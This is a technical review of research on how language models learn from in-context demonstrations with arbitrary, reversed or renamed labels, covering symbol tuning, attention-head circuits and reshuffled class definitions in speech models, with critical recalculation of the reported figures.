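A model must identify which words count as answers before it can choose the right one for a text. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that models stop at that first step and retrieve an answer from the demonstrated words regardless of what the text means. Liu tested six base models with up to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat.

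When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. The low figure overstates the failure because Liu tests only descriptions of dogs here. A model that always answers "cat" therefore scores 0%, although it would be right half the time on a balanced test. All eight examples also fit the rule "always answer cat". Placing one correctly labelled dog immediately before the query raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but placing it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

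Liu's main argument is based on another condition, in which each demonstration was randomly labeled with one of five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit, orb). The models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to these five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". According to Liu, a Bayesian learner would treat varied nonsense as uninformative and return to sensible answers, so the models must be retrieving words instead of inferring a task.

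This reading has several problems. The nonsense words have no consistent relation to the animals, so the models had no mapping to learn, and failing to use one is no evidence against task learning. A Bayesian learner could also infer the vocabulary from the examples. Suppose, as an invented example, that it considers two hypotheses. Under the first, labels name the animal, except that 1% are slips in which any of 10,000 words may appear. Under the second, every label is an arbitrary word from the same 10,000. A particular nonsense word has a probability of one in a million under the first hypothesis and one in 10,000 under the second. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of arbitrary words by 100, and eight of them multiply the odds by

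100⁸ = 10¹⁶.

After this, the learner would hardly expect sensible labels anymore. Because the prompt repeats the same few words, the learner would also come to expect those words. Liu's observations are close to what Bayes' rule predicts.

The nonsense labels may not be the cause of the low probability of "dog". In a related task with four animals, three models without demonstrations gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2%, because many other continuations are possible, but they still ranked the correct animal first at least 80% of the time. In the same task, Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrated labels but kept "cat", "bird" and "fish". The probability of "dog" for dogs was 3.5% in Pythia-1B, 34.5% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40.9% in Qwen3-8B. A learner that inferred from the other three labels that labels name animals would do this, while a model limited to the words it had seen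 could not.

Liu also found that the correct animal was almost always recoverable from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, even when every demonstration had the wrong label, and that only later layers replaced it. Bayes' rule constrains a model's final answer but not the order of the computation, so this finding doesn't rule out Bayesian inference, although Liu thinks it does. For example, a model that has to write "foo" for every dog would also need to recognise the dog first.

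### How a label becomes attached to an answer

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that the model first computes the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, and that later layers convert it into whatever labels the demonstrations use.

They test this by copying the activations at the last prompt position from one run into another, one layer at a time. In the first run, the labels are "true" and "false", and the model is about to answer "true". In the second, "cat" replaces "true" and "dog" replaces "false", the test item is different, and the model is about to answer "dog". If the copied activations contained the label word itself, the second run would produce "true". If they contained only the predicted class, not yet converted to a label word, it would produce "cat".

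In Gemma-7B, "cat" was most frequent when Tao and colleagues copied layers 18 to 20, and they report the same pattern in models with up to 70 billion parameters on inference, sentiment and news topics. They mainly included cases where the model's accuracy was above 70%, so their account mostly covers successful renaming. It also supports Pan and colleagues' own doubt about arbitrary labels, since the inference step may be a familiar task and the model may learn only the last step from the prompt.

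Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace the second step through individual attention heads. They studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts with two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, in which a sentence about an unpleasant meal might have the label "bar" and one about a pleasant evening the label "foo". In their account, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the word "bar" and the class "unpleasant". When the model reaches the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the labels whose classes match.

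To check this, Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the other. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats in a prompt with six demonstrations. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Apparently, the sentence's class is the only thing about it that affects the answer.

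The models detect whether any label has appeared twice, and if none has, the heads mostly copy nothing. The models gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. This may explain why Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets with one "foo" and one "bar" example but not with two or more of each, an earlier result that Wei and colleagues could not account for.

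Gao and Gao then used real words as labels, once in their usual sense and once reversed. The two margins, each measured towards the label that the demonstrations indicate, separate what the demonstrations contribute (R) from what the words' meaning contributes (P):

m_usual = R + P and m_reversed = R − P

For Qwen3-4B, m_usual was 5.4 and R was 2.86, which makes P about 2.5 and m_reversed about 0.3. With reversed labels the two influences almost cancel, so a model like this sometimes follows one and sometimes the other, much as the open models in Krishna Kumar's experiment did. The copying heads contribute to R, while P lies outside this circuit and depends heavily on the layers that process each position separately. Task learning and task recognition, which Pan and colleagues had distinguished only by behaviour, therefore use at least partly separate mechanisms. Across one model family from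 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a group of suppressing heads counteracted word meaning more strongly in the models that handled reversed labels better, which supports some role for size.

With arbitrary labels, the margin was roughly 1.8 nats, about a third of the margin with the usual words. That is less than R, so renaming the labels appears to weaken learning from the demonstrations as well as remove the influence of word meaning. Gao and Gao found that the model uses additional copying heads when the labels are meaningful.

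A model can only attach a label to a feature that it already represents. When the class depended on the third letter of a word or on whether a number was odd or even, more demonstrations didn't help, but inserting the missing class information by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Topic and sentiment both worked, and the same heads attached an arbitrary label to sentences about food as readily as to pleasant ones. Gao and Gao did not combine the two features in one prompt, but nothing in this mechanism would favour sentiment over topic if the two always occurred together.

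### Renamed labels in content moderation

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) compared label words on the task of detecting advertisements for drugs, gambling and other illegal offers in search results and Twitter posts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the labels "benign" and "illicit" with their usual meanings, the same labels with their meanings swapped, and abstract labels such as 0 and 1 or A and B.

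With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the usual labels did best, while reversed and abstract labels did poorly. From 32 demonstrations on, both did as well as the usual labels or slightly better. This is more evidence against a strict size limit, since the model has 7 billion parameters and is instruction-tuned. Advertisements may be easier than film reviews if the model associates "illicit" less firmly with these texts than it associates "positive" with praise. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues got their best results by choosing demonstrations similar to the query. If they did so here, the model could often succeed by copying the label of a similar demonstration.

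With 12 illegal categories and a benign one, meaningful labels were clearly better at every number of demonstrations. This is easy to understand from the size of the problem. Two abstract labels can be assigned to two classes in only 2 ways, but 13 labels can be assigned to 13 classes in

13! ≈ 6.2 billion

ways. The demonstrations are also spread more thinly. If a user draws 32 of them at random from 13 equally common classes, the expected number of classes that never appear is 13 × (12/13)³², or about one. A model could still guess that an advertisement for a casino belongs under "gambling", but it has no way of knowing that the right answer is "K".

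Wu and colleagues also report that false alarms rose from 8% to 42% without "explicit semantic labels". That comparison appears to involve demonstrations with no labels, so it doesn't measure how much abstract labels worsen performance.

### When renaming is worth its cost

Renaming the labels helps most when the user's classes conflict with the usual meaning of their names. For example, an instruction-tuned model may keep sorting the hospital's letters by sentiment despite the demonstrations. The results on reversed labels suggest that renaming works better than relying on a few examples to override a word's usual meaning, especially in smaller models.

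If the usual label words already mean what the user intends, renaming them has little benefit and can reduce accuracy. The loss was negligible for code-davinci-002 with 16 demonstrations per class, and for the Mistral model once it had 32 demonstrations of a two-class task. It was large for small models on harder tasks such as RTE, for prompts with only one or two examples per class, and for the task with 13 categories. Someone who renames the labels should show each one several times, in mixed order, and with a small model should also remove words like "Sentiment" from the template. Renaming in the prompt alone is hard to recommend for tasks with many classes. Symbol tuning, which trains a model on arbitrary labels, might remove some of the loss.

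None of these experiments compared ordinary label words with arbitrary ones on inputs containing a planted irrelevant cue, so they provide no evidence that renaming the labels makes a model rely less on such a cue.

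## Symbol tuning: training on arbitrary labels without instructions

Renaming the labels in a prompt can lower accuracy, especially in small models, which have had little practice with meaningless labels. Symbol tuning, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, provides that practice. It fine-tunes models on many prompts with arbitrary labels and no instruction, so that the models get used to learning from the demonstrations.

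### The procedure

Each training prompt comes about in the following way:

1. Pick one of 22 public classification datasets, which cover tasks such as sentiment analysis, natural language inference and paraphrase detection.
2. Leave out the instruction and pick one of ten short templates at random, such as "Input" and "Output" or "X =" and "Y =".
3. For each class, draw a symbol from a set of about 30,000 and use it throughout the prompt. The symbols are whole numbers, short combinations of letters and English words.
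4. Add 2 to 10 demonstrations per class and a query from the same dataset.
5. Train the model to answer with the symbol for the query's class.

The symbols change from one prompt to the next. One published training prompt labels phrases from the SST-2 film reviews "1132" for positive and "peter" for negative. The table shows four of its eight demonstrations and the query, with an ordinary prompt for comparison.

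| Text | Ordinary prompt | Symbol-tuning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What is the sentiment of this? | none |
| four-star movie | positive | 1132 |
| can't act | negative | peter |
| terrifically entertaining specimen | positive | 1132 |
| dumb | negative | peter |
| Query: not-so-funny | correct answer: negative | correct answer: peter |

Wei and colleagues tuned Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, plus a second 62-billion-parameter version with longer pretraining (62B-cont). They tuned the largest model for 1,000 steps and the others for 4,000, compared with 21,000 to 60,000 steps for the original instruction tuning. A thousand steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPUv4 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

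### Why the model has to read the examples

Suppose a prompt has K classes and a random assignment of K symbols to them. Consider a model that knows which symbols occur but ignores which texts they accompany. Even if it recognises the query's class with certainty, each symbol is equally likely to be the right one. Write q(s) for the probability that the model gives to symbol s. Its expected loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct symbol, is

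L = −(1/K) Σ log q(s).

The average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/K, and therefore

L ≥ −log(1/K) = log K.

This limit is 0.69 nats for two classes and 1.79 nats for six, the most classes in any of the 22 datasets. To get below it, a model has to use the pairing of texts and symbols. Ordinary labels impose no such limit, because a model can learn to answer "negative" for "not-so-funny" without any demonstrations.

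A model that ignored which symbols occur in the prompt would have to spread its probability over all 30,000, for a loss of about log 30,000 = 10.3 nats. With two classes, most of the possible improvement in training therefore comes from answering with one of the symbols in the prompt, and only the last 0.69 nats come from learning what each symbol means.

Those 0.69 nats are one bit of information, enough to specify whether "peter" stands for praise or complaint. As with arbitrary labels in general, the model can still identify the task as sentiment analysis from the reviews, so it doesn't have to learn a new one.

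### The origin in image classification

Researchers who train networks to classify images from a few examples had already met the same problem. They train each network on many small tasks, each with a few labelled images from several classes and a new image to classify. If dogs were class 1 in every task, a network could store this in its weights and ignore the labelled images. It would do well in training but fail on classes it had never seen.

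Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. In its complete form,

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the network's answer, D the labelled examples, x the new image and θ what the network has learned across tasks. The equation means that the answer doesn't depend on the examples once x and θ are fixed. The usual protection is to reassign the class numbers at random in each task, so that no fixed rule can solve them all.

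The practice is older than this analysis. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) shuffles labels between tasks to keep a network from gradually storing the link between images and classes in its weights. *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations* (2017) uses arbitrary labels that change from task to task, and credits the setup to work from 2001 and 2016. Wei and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as a precedent for symbol tuning.

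Language models pose a harder problem than image networks in one respect, because they have already learned the meaning of labels such as "positive" in pretraining. Symbol tuning has to make the model rely on that meaning less. A label such as "class 1" has no meaning for an image network before training, so shuffling only has to prevent an association from forming.

Shuffling isn't possible for every task. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medication, where each patient is a separate task and the patient's history provides the examples. Drugs can't be assigned to symptoms at random, because the right drug depends on the symptoms. For such cases, they propose limiting how much information the network can store in its weights or take directly from the new input. Symbol tuning has a similar restriction. Wei and colleagues used only classification tasks because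 it is unclear how to replace longer answers, such as a summary, with symbols.

### Results on new tasks

Wei and colleagues tested the models on eleven classification tasks that neither symbol tuning nor instruction tuning had included, such as detecting hate speech or unfair terms of service. Each prompt had four demonstrations per class, and the symbols came from a separate set of about 270,000. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

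| Model | Usual labels, instruction | Usual labels, no instruction | Symbols, instruction | Symbols, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B-cont | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

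Every model improved when the labels were symbols. With the usual labels, the three larger models improved slightly and the smallest lost 6 to 7 points. The test used only 704 items in total, so an average near 70% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Most of the small gains with the usual labels could therefore be due to chance, but most of the gains with symbols are too large for that.

The largest model's average gain of 5.5 points without instructions comes almost entirely from two of the eleven tasks, recognising complaints on Twitter (62 to 92%) and recognising legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision (66 to 94%). The average gain on the other nine is only about 0.3 points, and accuracy at separating subjective from objective sentences fell from 77 to 60%. The 62B model, by contrast, improved on ten of the eleven.

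Although the tuning prompts contained no instructions, adding instructions at test time still helped the tuned models. With symbols as labels, it raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. A minimal task description may be useful in training, but that doesn't justify omitting the description when using the model. The tuned 540B model was still more accurate with the usual labels than with symbols.

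### Rules for lists and strings

If symbol tuning makes models better at learning from examples in general, it should also help with tasks that have no class labels. Wei and colleagues tested this with twenty tasks in which the model is given four pairs of number lists and must work out the rule, such as removing the last element. A second test used strings of zeros and ones, with rules such as swapping the two digits.

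To check whether additional training alone would help, they also continued the original instruction tuning for the same number of steps. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Lists: original | Lists: more instruction tuning | Lists: symbol tuning | Strings: original | Strings: more instruction tuning | Strings: symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
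| 62B | 56.1 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 76.5 |
| 62B-cont | 54.7 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| 540B | 69.5 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

Symbol tuning did best in every row, even though its training data contained no tasks of this kind. This is the best evidence that it teaches more than how to handle odd label words. But for the 62B-cont model, additional instruction tuning produced about two thirds of the gain on lists. The largest model, 540B, gained little on either test. All the percentages for strings are multiples of 1/85, so that test probably had 85 items, and the 540B model's gain on it would be four more correct answers.

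### Reversed labels and the choice of symbols

Instruction-tuned models tend to use the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" even when the demonstrations reverse them. Wei and colleagues used six two-class datasets to test whether symbol tuning changes this, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the reversed labels. Symbol tuning raised the 540B model's accuracy from 20.7% to 54.7%, whereas with more instruction tuning its accuracy was 19.2%. The other models improved by a similar amount, to between 53% and 62%.

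This is a large change, but it only brings the models to about chance. They followed the reversed labels clearly better than chance on three of the datasets but still did poorly on the others. In the hospital example, a symbol-tuned model would be less likely to sort the letters by sentiment, but the hospital could not rely on it to use "positive" as the demonstrations do.

Another experiment used one kind of symbol at a time and left out the 540B model. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy with reversed labels, and the last gives the smallest model's accuracy with the usual labels and an instruction.

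| Symbols in tuning | 8B, reversed | 62B, reversed | 62B-cont, reversed | 8B, usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 26.5 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 63.9 |
| Whole numbers | 33.3 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| Letter combinations | 34.3 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 63.5 |
| Words | 54.8 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| All three | 53.0 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement on reversed labels depends on having real words among the symbols. Whole numbers or letter combinations alone produced only about 15 to 30% of the gain from all three kinds together. This makes sense because a model that has often seen "peter" stand for a bad review has learned to disregard what a word normally means, and a number has less meaning to disregard. The same lesson seems to harm the smallest model on the usual labels, where the meaning of the words would have helped. Whole numbers avoided this loss and still raised its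 accuracy on new symbols, so they may be the safer choice for a small model whose users mostly want ordinary labels.

These comparisons are rough, though. With the usual labels, the mixture of all three kinds did worse than each kind alone, which is hard to explain unless results vary considerably between training runs.

### Harm to other abilities

On two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, symbol tuning changed the larger models' accuracy by about one point in either direction. The smallest model lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 3.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. When the smallest model had to write out its reasoning, symbol tuning lowered its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 30.5% to 17.7%, but lowered it very little on MMLU. Wei and colleagues found no explanation for the large drop on BIG-Bench Hard.

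On one task, a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 3.6% after symbol tuning. Guessing would give about 50%, so the tuned model probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form. All its tuning prompts had asked for only a symbol, which may have damaged its ability to reason in writing before answering.

Symbol tuning also needs a variety of datasets, since tuning on only one or two improved accuracy with symbols but reduced it with the usual labels. Adding instruction-tuning data to the mixture did not prevent the smallest model from losing accuracy. Most of the gains on symbols came with a mixture containing 16% symbol data, but improving accuracy on reversed labels required a larger share.

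The 540B model's performance declined in all four settings after 1,000 training steps, and its reported results are from step 1,000. The comparison of training lengths used the same eleven tasks as the main evaluation, which probably makes the largest model look somewhat better than it would on entirely new tasks.

### A random symbol for every demonstration

If symbol tuning works because the models learn a mapping, it should fail when the labels follow no mapping. Wei and colleagues tested this on all but the largest model by drawing a separate random symbol for each demonstration instead of one for each class. Two bad reviews in the same prompt might then be labeled "peter" and "4839".

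With symbols as labels, the models lost the benefit, doing no better than without tuning and sometimes worse. With the usual labels, they did worse than without tuning, although the 8B model lost less than it had with consistent symbols. Evidently, exposure to strange labels is not enough, and each symbol has to stand for the same class throughout a prompt.

But the control may remove more than the mapping. If the query's symbol is also a new draw from 30,000, it will rarely appear elsewhere in the prompt, so the model can't learn to answer with a symbol it has seen there. Untuned models don't seem to do this already, since they scored well below random guessing with one demonstration per class. A better control would draw two symbols for each prompt and assign them at random to the demonstrations and the query. The model could then learn to choose from the symbols in the prompt, but not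 what they mean.

The results on reversed labels help with this question because "positive" and "negative" are familiar answers, so a model can't improve there just by learning that odd words can be labels. To improve, it has to rely more on the demonstrations or less on what the words usually mean.

### Later work

Wei and colleagues say it is an open question how symbol tuning would affect other model families and models without instruction tuning. The gains with symbols were smallest in the 540B model, so it is uncertain how much today's best models would benefit.

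Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, use the same eleven tasks but fine-tune a separate model for each, on few-shot prompts made from that task's 50 to 100 labelled examples. Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters reached 84.3, 85.1 and 86.4% this way, compared with 74.9, 82.1 and 82.5% when the examples appeared only in the prompt. Even the smallest nearly matched the symbol-tuned 540B model's 84.4%.

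This isn't a replication, and the comparison favours the newer method because symbol tuning has to work on tasks outside its training. But for someone with one task and fifty labelled examples, training on that task may be the easier way to reach high accuracy. Such training offers no obvious protection against an irrelevant cue, since a cue in those examples would appear in both the training data and the prompt.

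Agrawal and Ganapathy compared their reshuffled definitions with symbol tuning, which they applied to a speech model using class names such as "alpha" and "beta". In a model without symbol tuning, Gao and Gao found 37 attention heads that help copy the answer only when the labels are meaningful. With arbitrary labels, these heads attend to the same positions but contribute almost nothing. Symbol tuning might work partly by making such heads useful for any label. Examining a model before and after tuning could test this.

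### Whether tuned models resist a planted cue

None of the experiments in *Symbol Tuning* includes a planted cue, so they don't show whether the tuned models are less likely to follow one. The log K argument doesn't show this either, because it only rules out ignoring the demonstrations, and a model that uses them can still learn the wrong rule.

Suppose that in a two-class training dataset, mentioning food predicts the right class 90% of the time. A model that uses the demonstrations only to find out which symbol goes with food can reach a loss of

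−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33 nats,

less than half of the 0.69 nats it would get by ignoring them. Training therefore rewards the food cue, though it rewards the actual opinion more if the model can recognise it reliably. The opinion has an advantage only because of the 10% of reviews in which the two disagree, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same reviews would provide that advantage too.

Either result is plausible. The 22 datasets contain different accidental correlations, so a model can't succeed on all of them with one fixed cue, and training on them might favour features that matter more generally. But symbol tuning also trains a model to rely on the demonstrations over its prior knowledge. In the review prompt with the cold curry, the usual meaning of "negative" kept the model from following the food cue, so a tuned model might follow that cue more often.

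Repeating Tang and colleagues' planted-sentence experiment on the same model before and after symbol tuning would be a direct test. Running it once with the labels "positive" and "negative" and once with arbitrary symbols would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the labels in the prompt.

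## Reshuffled class definitions in a speech model

Agrawal and Ganapathy permuted the written definitions of familiar class names between training batches, whereas symbol tuning renames the classes. They tested whether permuting the definitions helps a speech model with new tasks and how much it worsens performance on the training task.

### The training prompts

The experiments use SALMONN, a 13-billion-parameter model that attaches a speech encoder to a text language model. The instruction, definitions and demonstrations are text, and the query is a recording.

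Agrawal and Ganapathy trained the model on one task at a time. One task is to classify the sentiment of clips from YouTube videos as positive, negative or neutral. The other uses scripted calls between bank employees and customers. The model has to name everything a speaker is doing, such as acknowledging or thanking, from a list of 18 "dialogue acts". For each task they compared three kinds of training:

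- ordinary training, with the usual names and definitions
- symbol training, with names such as "alpha" and "beta"
- reshuffled training, with the usual names but permuted definitions, in all six orders for sentiment and ten random ones for dialogue acts

*Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (Agrawal and Ganapathy, 2026) includes a full prompt for a later version of the method. The prompt has the same parts, and the table shows how they differ between the three kinds of training.

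| Part | Ordinary | Symbols | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Identify all dialogue actions that apply | the same | the same |
| One of 18 definitions | acknowledge: shows understanding or receipt of information | vfeld: shows understanding or receipt of information | answer_general: shows understanding or receipt of information |
| Demonstration: "sure, I can help you with that" | acknowledge | vfeld | answer_general |
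| Query: a recording of an acknowledgement | correct answer: acknowledge | correct answer: vfeld | correct answer: answer_general |

In the reshuffled prompt, "answer_general" means acknowledging in both the definition and the demonstration. In the 2025 tests, each name had its usual definition again.

### Results on new tasks

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for prompts with five demonstrations. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and the like and giving their type, was used only for testing.

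| Test task | Training task | No fine-tuning | Ordinary | Symbols | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | Sentiment | 12.5 | 19.3 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| Sentiment | Dialogue acts | 28.3 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Named entities | Sentiment | 1.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Dialogue acts | Dialogue acts | 12.5 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment | Sentiment | 28.3 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 54.3 |

Reshuffled training did best in each of the first three rows, where the test task is new. But it led symbols on sentiment by only 0.7 points. The test has 3,553 recordings, so even a plain accuracy near 45% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Averaged over one to five demonstrations, symbols were slightly ahead, at 42.4 against 42.1.

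The gain on dialogue acts is much larger, but partly because the baseline is weak. With one demonstration, SALMONN scored 31.6 without fine-tuning and only 24.2 after ordinary training on sentiment. A model trained to choose one of three sentiments may do badly at listing several of 18 acts. Reshuffling gained 28 points over ordinary training at five demonstrations, but about 15 over the untuned model's best score.

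Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training also depends on the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the models trained with reshuffled definitions scored 3.8 on dialogue acts, 36.2 on sentiment and 8.3 on named entities, at most 3 points more than after ordinary training. The untuned model also scored 36.2 on sentiment. These prompts still included the definitions, so the models had apparently learned little about using definitions for a new task.

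They may have learned to copy labels from similar examples instead. Agrawal and Ganapathy chose the demonstrations for each query by comparing its transcript with labelled examples from the test task's own training and validation data. They present the method as a way to avoid labelling data for each new task, but this selection needs a stock of labelled examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested how much such examples help by themselves. On two datasets of political texts, similar demonstrations greatly improved Mistral-7B's answers. A simple vote among the same demonstrations' labels, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93% of that improvement.

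Reshuffled training would reward such copying, because the labels in the demonstrations always fit the current definitions. Comparing the score of 47.0 on the dialogue-act task with the score from a vote among the five demonstrations would show how much the model itself contributes.

### The cost on the training task

Ordinary labels did best when the test task was the same as the training task. Reshuffling lowered F1 from 52.5 to 45.8 on dialogue acts and from 64.7 to 54.3 on sentiment. Symbols lowered F1 about as much as reshuffling did on dialogue acts, but by only 1.5 points on sentiment.

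The score on dialogue acts dropped far more with fewer demonstrations, falling from 50.0 to 16.7 with only one. The model trained on sentiment with reshuffled definitions scored 41.1 on the same test without being trained on dialogue acts, so training on dialogue acts with reshuffled definitions was evidently worse than not training on them.

The number of possible permutations may explain this. Three definitions have 3! = 6 orders, and each name keeps its own definition in two of them. Eighteen definitions have

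18! ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁵

orders, and training used ten. If Agrawal and Ganapathy drew these ten independently and uniformly, the probability that a given name never appeared with its own definition is

(17/18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56.

More than half of the names would then have had a wrong meaning in all 15 passes through the training data, but the test required the model to use them in their proper sense. A model trained on sentiment had not learned these wrong meanings.

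Someone with enough labelled data for a task whose class definitions won't change therefore has little reason to reshuffle them. Reshuffling makes more sense when the classes will change after training or the model must handle tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

### The published percentages

Agrawal and Ganapathy also report how far reshuffled training on a different task falls short of ordinary training on the test task itself. They put the shortfall at 21.6% for dialogue acts and 54.5% for sentiment, but their own table gives smaller figures. Write U for the score after ordinary training on the test task and R for the score after reshuffled training on the other task, both averaged over one to five demonstrations. The shortfall relative to the upper bound U is

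(U − R) / U,

which gives

- dialogue acts: (51.7 − 43.1) / 51.7 ≈ 17%
- sentiment: (64.0 − 42.1) / 64.0 ≈ 34%.

Getting 54.5% requires including the scores without demonstrations and dividing by R instead of U. The 21.6% figure is close to the result for one demonstration alone, again divided by the lower score: (50.0 − 41.1) / 41.1 ≈ 21.7%. So the two published figures seem to come from different columns of the table, and both make the method look worse than it was.

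The reported improvements over ordinary training are 95.3% on dialogue acts, 10.1% on sentiment and 64.3% on named entities. These are supposed to be few-shot averages, but they match the table only if they include the scores without demonstrations. Without those scores, the averages are about 93%, 11% and 72%, so the conclusion stays the same.

### A retest on newer models

The 2025 results come from one model and three datasets and have no error bars. In the follow-up, Agrawal and Ganapathy tested the method on SALMONN again and on two newer speech models of about 8 billion parameters each, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio. They trained each model on three tasks together: dialogue acts, spoken emotions and English banking requests. The new tasks were banking requests in Indian-accented English, French and Korean, and emotions in singing. The prompts contained definitions but no demonstrations.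 The table gives average F1 after ordinary training and after reshuffled training.

| Model | New tasks, usual names | New tasks, symbols | Training tasks, usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.2 → 77.6 | 44.9 → 53.8 | 83.6 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 72.3 → 65.7 | 62.0 → 65.7 | 83.8 → 82.5 |
| SALMONN | 59.8 → 53.6 | 39.9 → 44.8 | 68.4 → 56.4 |

With the usual class names, reshuffling brought no real gain on new tasks, and two of the models lost more than 6 points. It helped only when the new classes had meaningless names. Scores on the training tasks barely fell in the newer models but fell 12 points in SALMONN, which Agrawal and Ganapathy trained only once and on less data.

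This result may not contradict the 2025 one, even though the new classes had their usual names there too. Without demonstrations, the gain was at most 3 points in 2025 as well. Ordinary training on three varied tasks is also a stronger comparison than training on sentiment alone. The largest gain came from training on sentiment alone and testing on dialogue acts with similar demonstrations. The follow-up did not repeat those conditions, so that gain still rests on a single experiment.

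The follow-up also gives a rough estimate of the missing error bars. Across three training runs, the reshuffled models' average on new tasks with symbols had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 4.7 for Qwen2-Audio, so Qwen2-Audio's gain of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance. With the usual names, the standard deviations were below 1 point, so Qwen2-Audio's loss of 6.6 points is less likely to be due to chance.

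Agrawal and Ganapathy left out the sentiment and named-entity datasets from the earlier 2025 study because the recordings appear in the pretraining data of the underlying models. Pretraining on a recording is different from training on its label, but "unseen" in the earlier study may apply only to the tasks, not the recordings.

### Whether the models follow the definitions

When class names match their definitions, a model can get the answer from the names alone, so its score doesn't show whether it uses the definitions. In the follow-up, Agrawal and Ganapathy therefore swapped the definitions at test time on the new tasks. After ordinary training, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 77.2 with the usual definitions to 16.5 with swapped ones. After a new version of reshuffled training, it scored 78.0 and 78.4, respectively.

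This is much better evidence than anything in the 2025 study that reshuffling can remove the label-word shortcut. The new version draws a new permutation for every training example and uses no demonstrations, so the model has to learn to use the definitions. In the hospital example, a model trained this way might sort the letters correctly when given a sentence that defines "positive" as a positive test result.

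The same model scored only 53.4 when the new classes had meaningless symbols for names. A version trained on changing symbols scored 66.3 on that test, but its score fell from 76.6 to 52.2 when the definitions were reshuffled among the usual names. Both versions had learned to use definitions, but each did best with the kind of label it was trained on.

Another experiment kept each symbol's meaning fixed throughout training. The model then scored 42.6 on new tasks with symbols, no better than after ordinary training (44.9). In the 2025 comparison, Agrawal and Ganapathy describe changing the definitions only for reshuffled training. If "alpha" kept the same meaning throughout symbol training, that fixed meaning, rather than the use of symbols, may explain the poor result for symbols on dialogue acts.

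Two studies of text models provide some independent evidence. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of categories in three political datasets and measured how Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B responded before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased agreement with the original labels by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, while agreement with the swapped definitions changed by −3.9 to +2.0 points. Ordinary training can make a model more accurate without making it follow the definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues did not test reshuffled training as a remedy.

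Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tried something like a remedy by fine-tuning the small model SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that define a label, term or rule, followed by a question that can be answered only from the definition. This raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three classification datasets, compared with training on the original documents behind the exercises. Accuracy with exchanged labels also rose on all three. But the models did slightly worse on some reasoning problems that also depended on definitions in the prompt.

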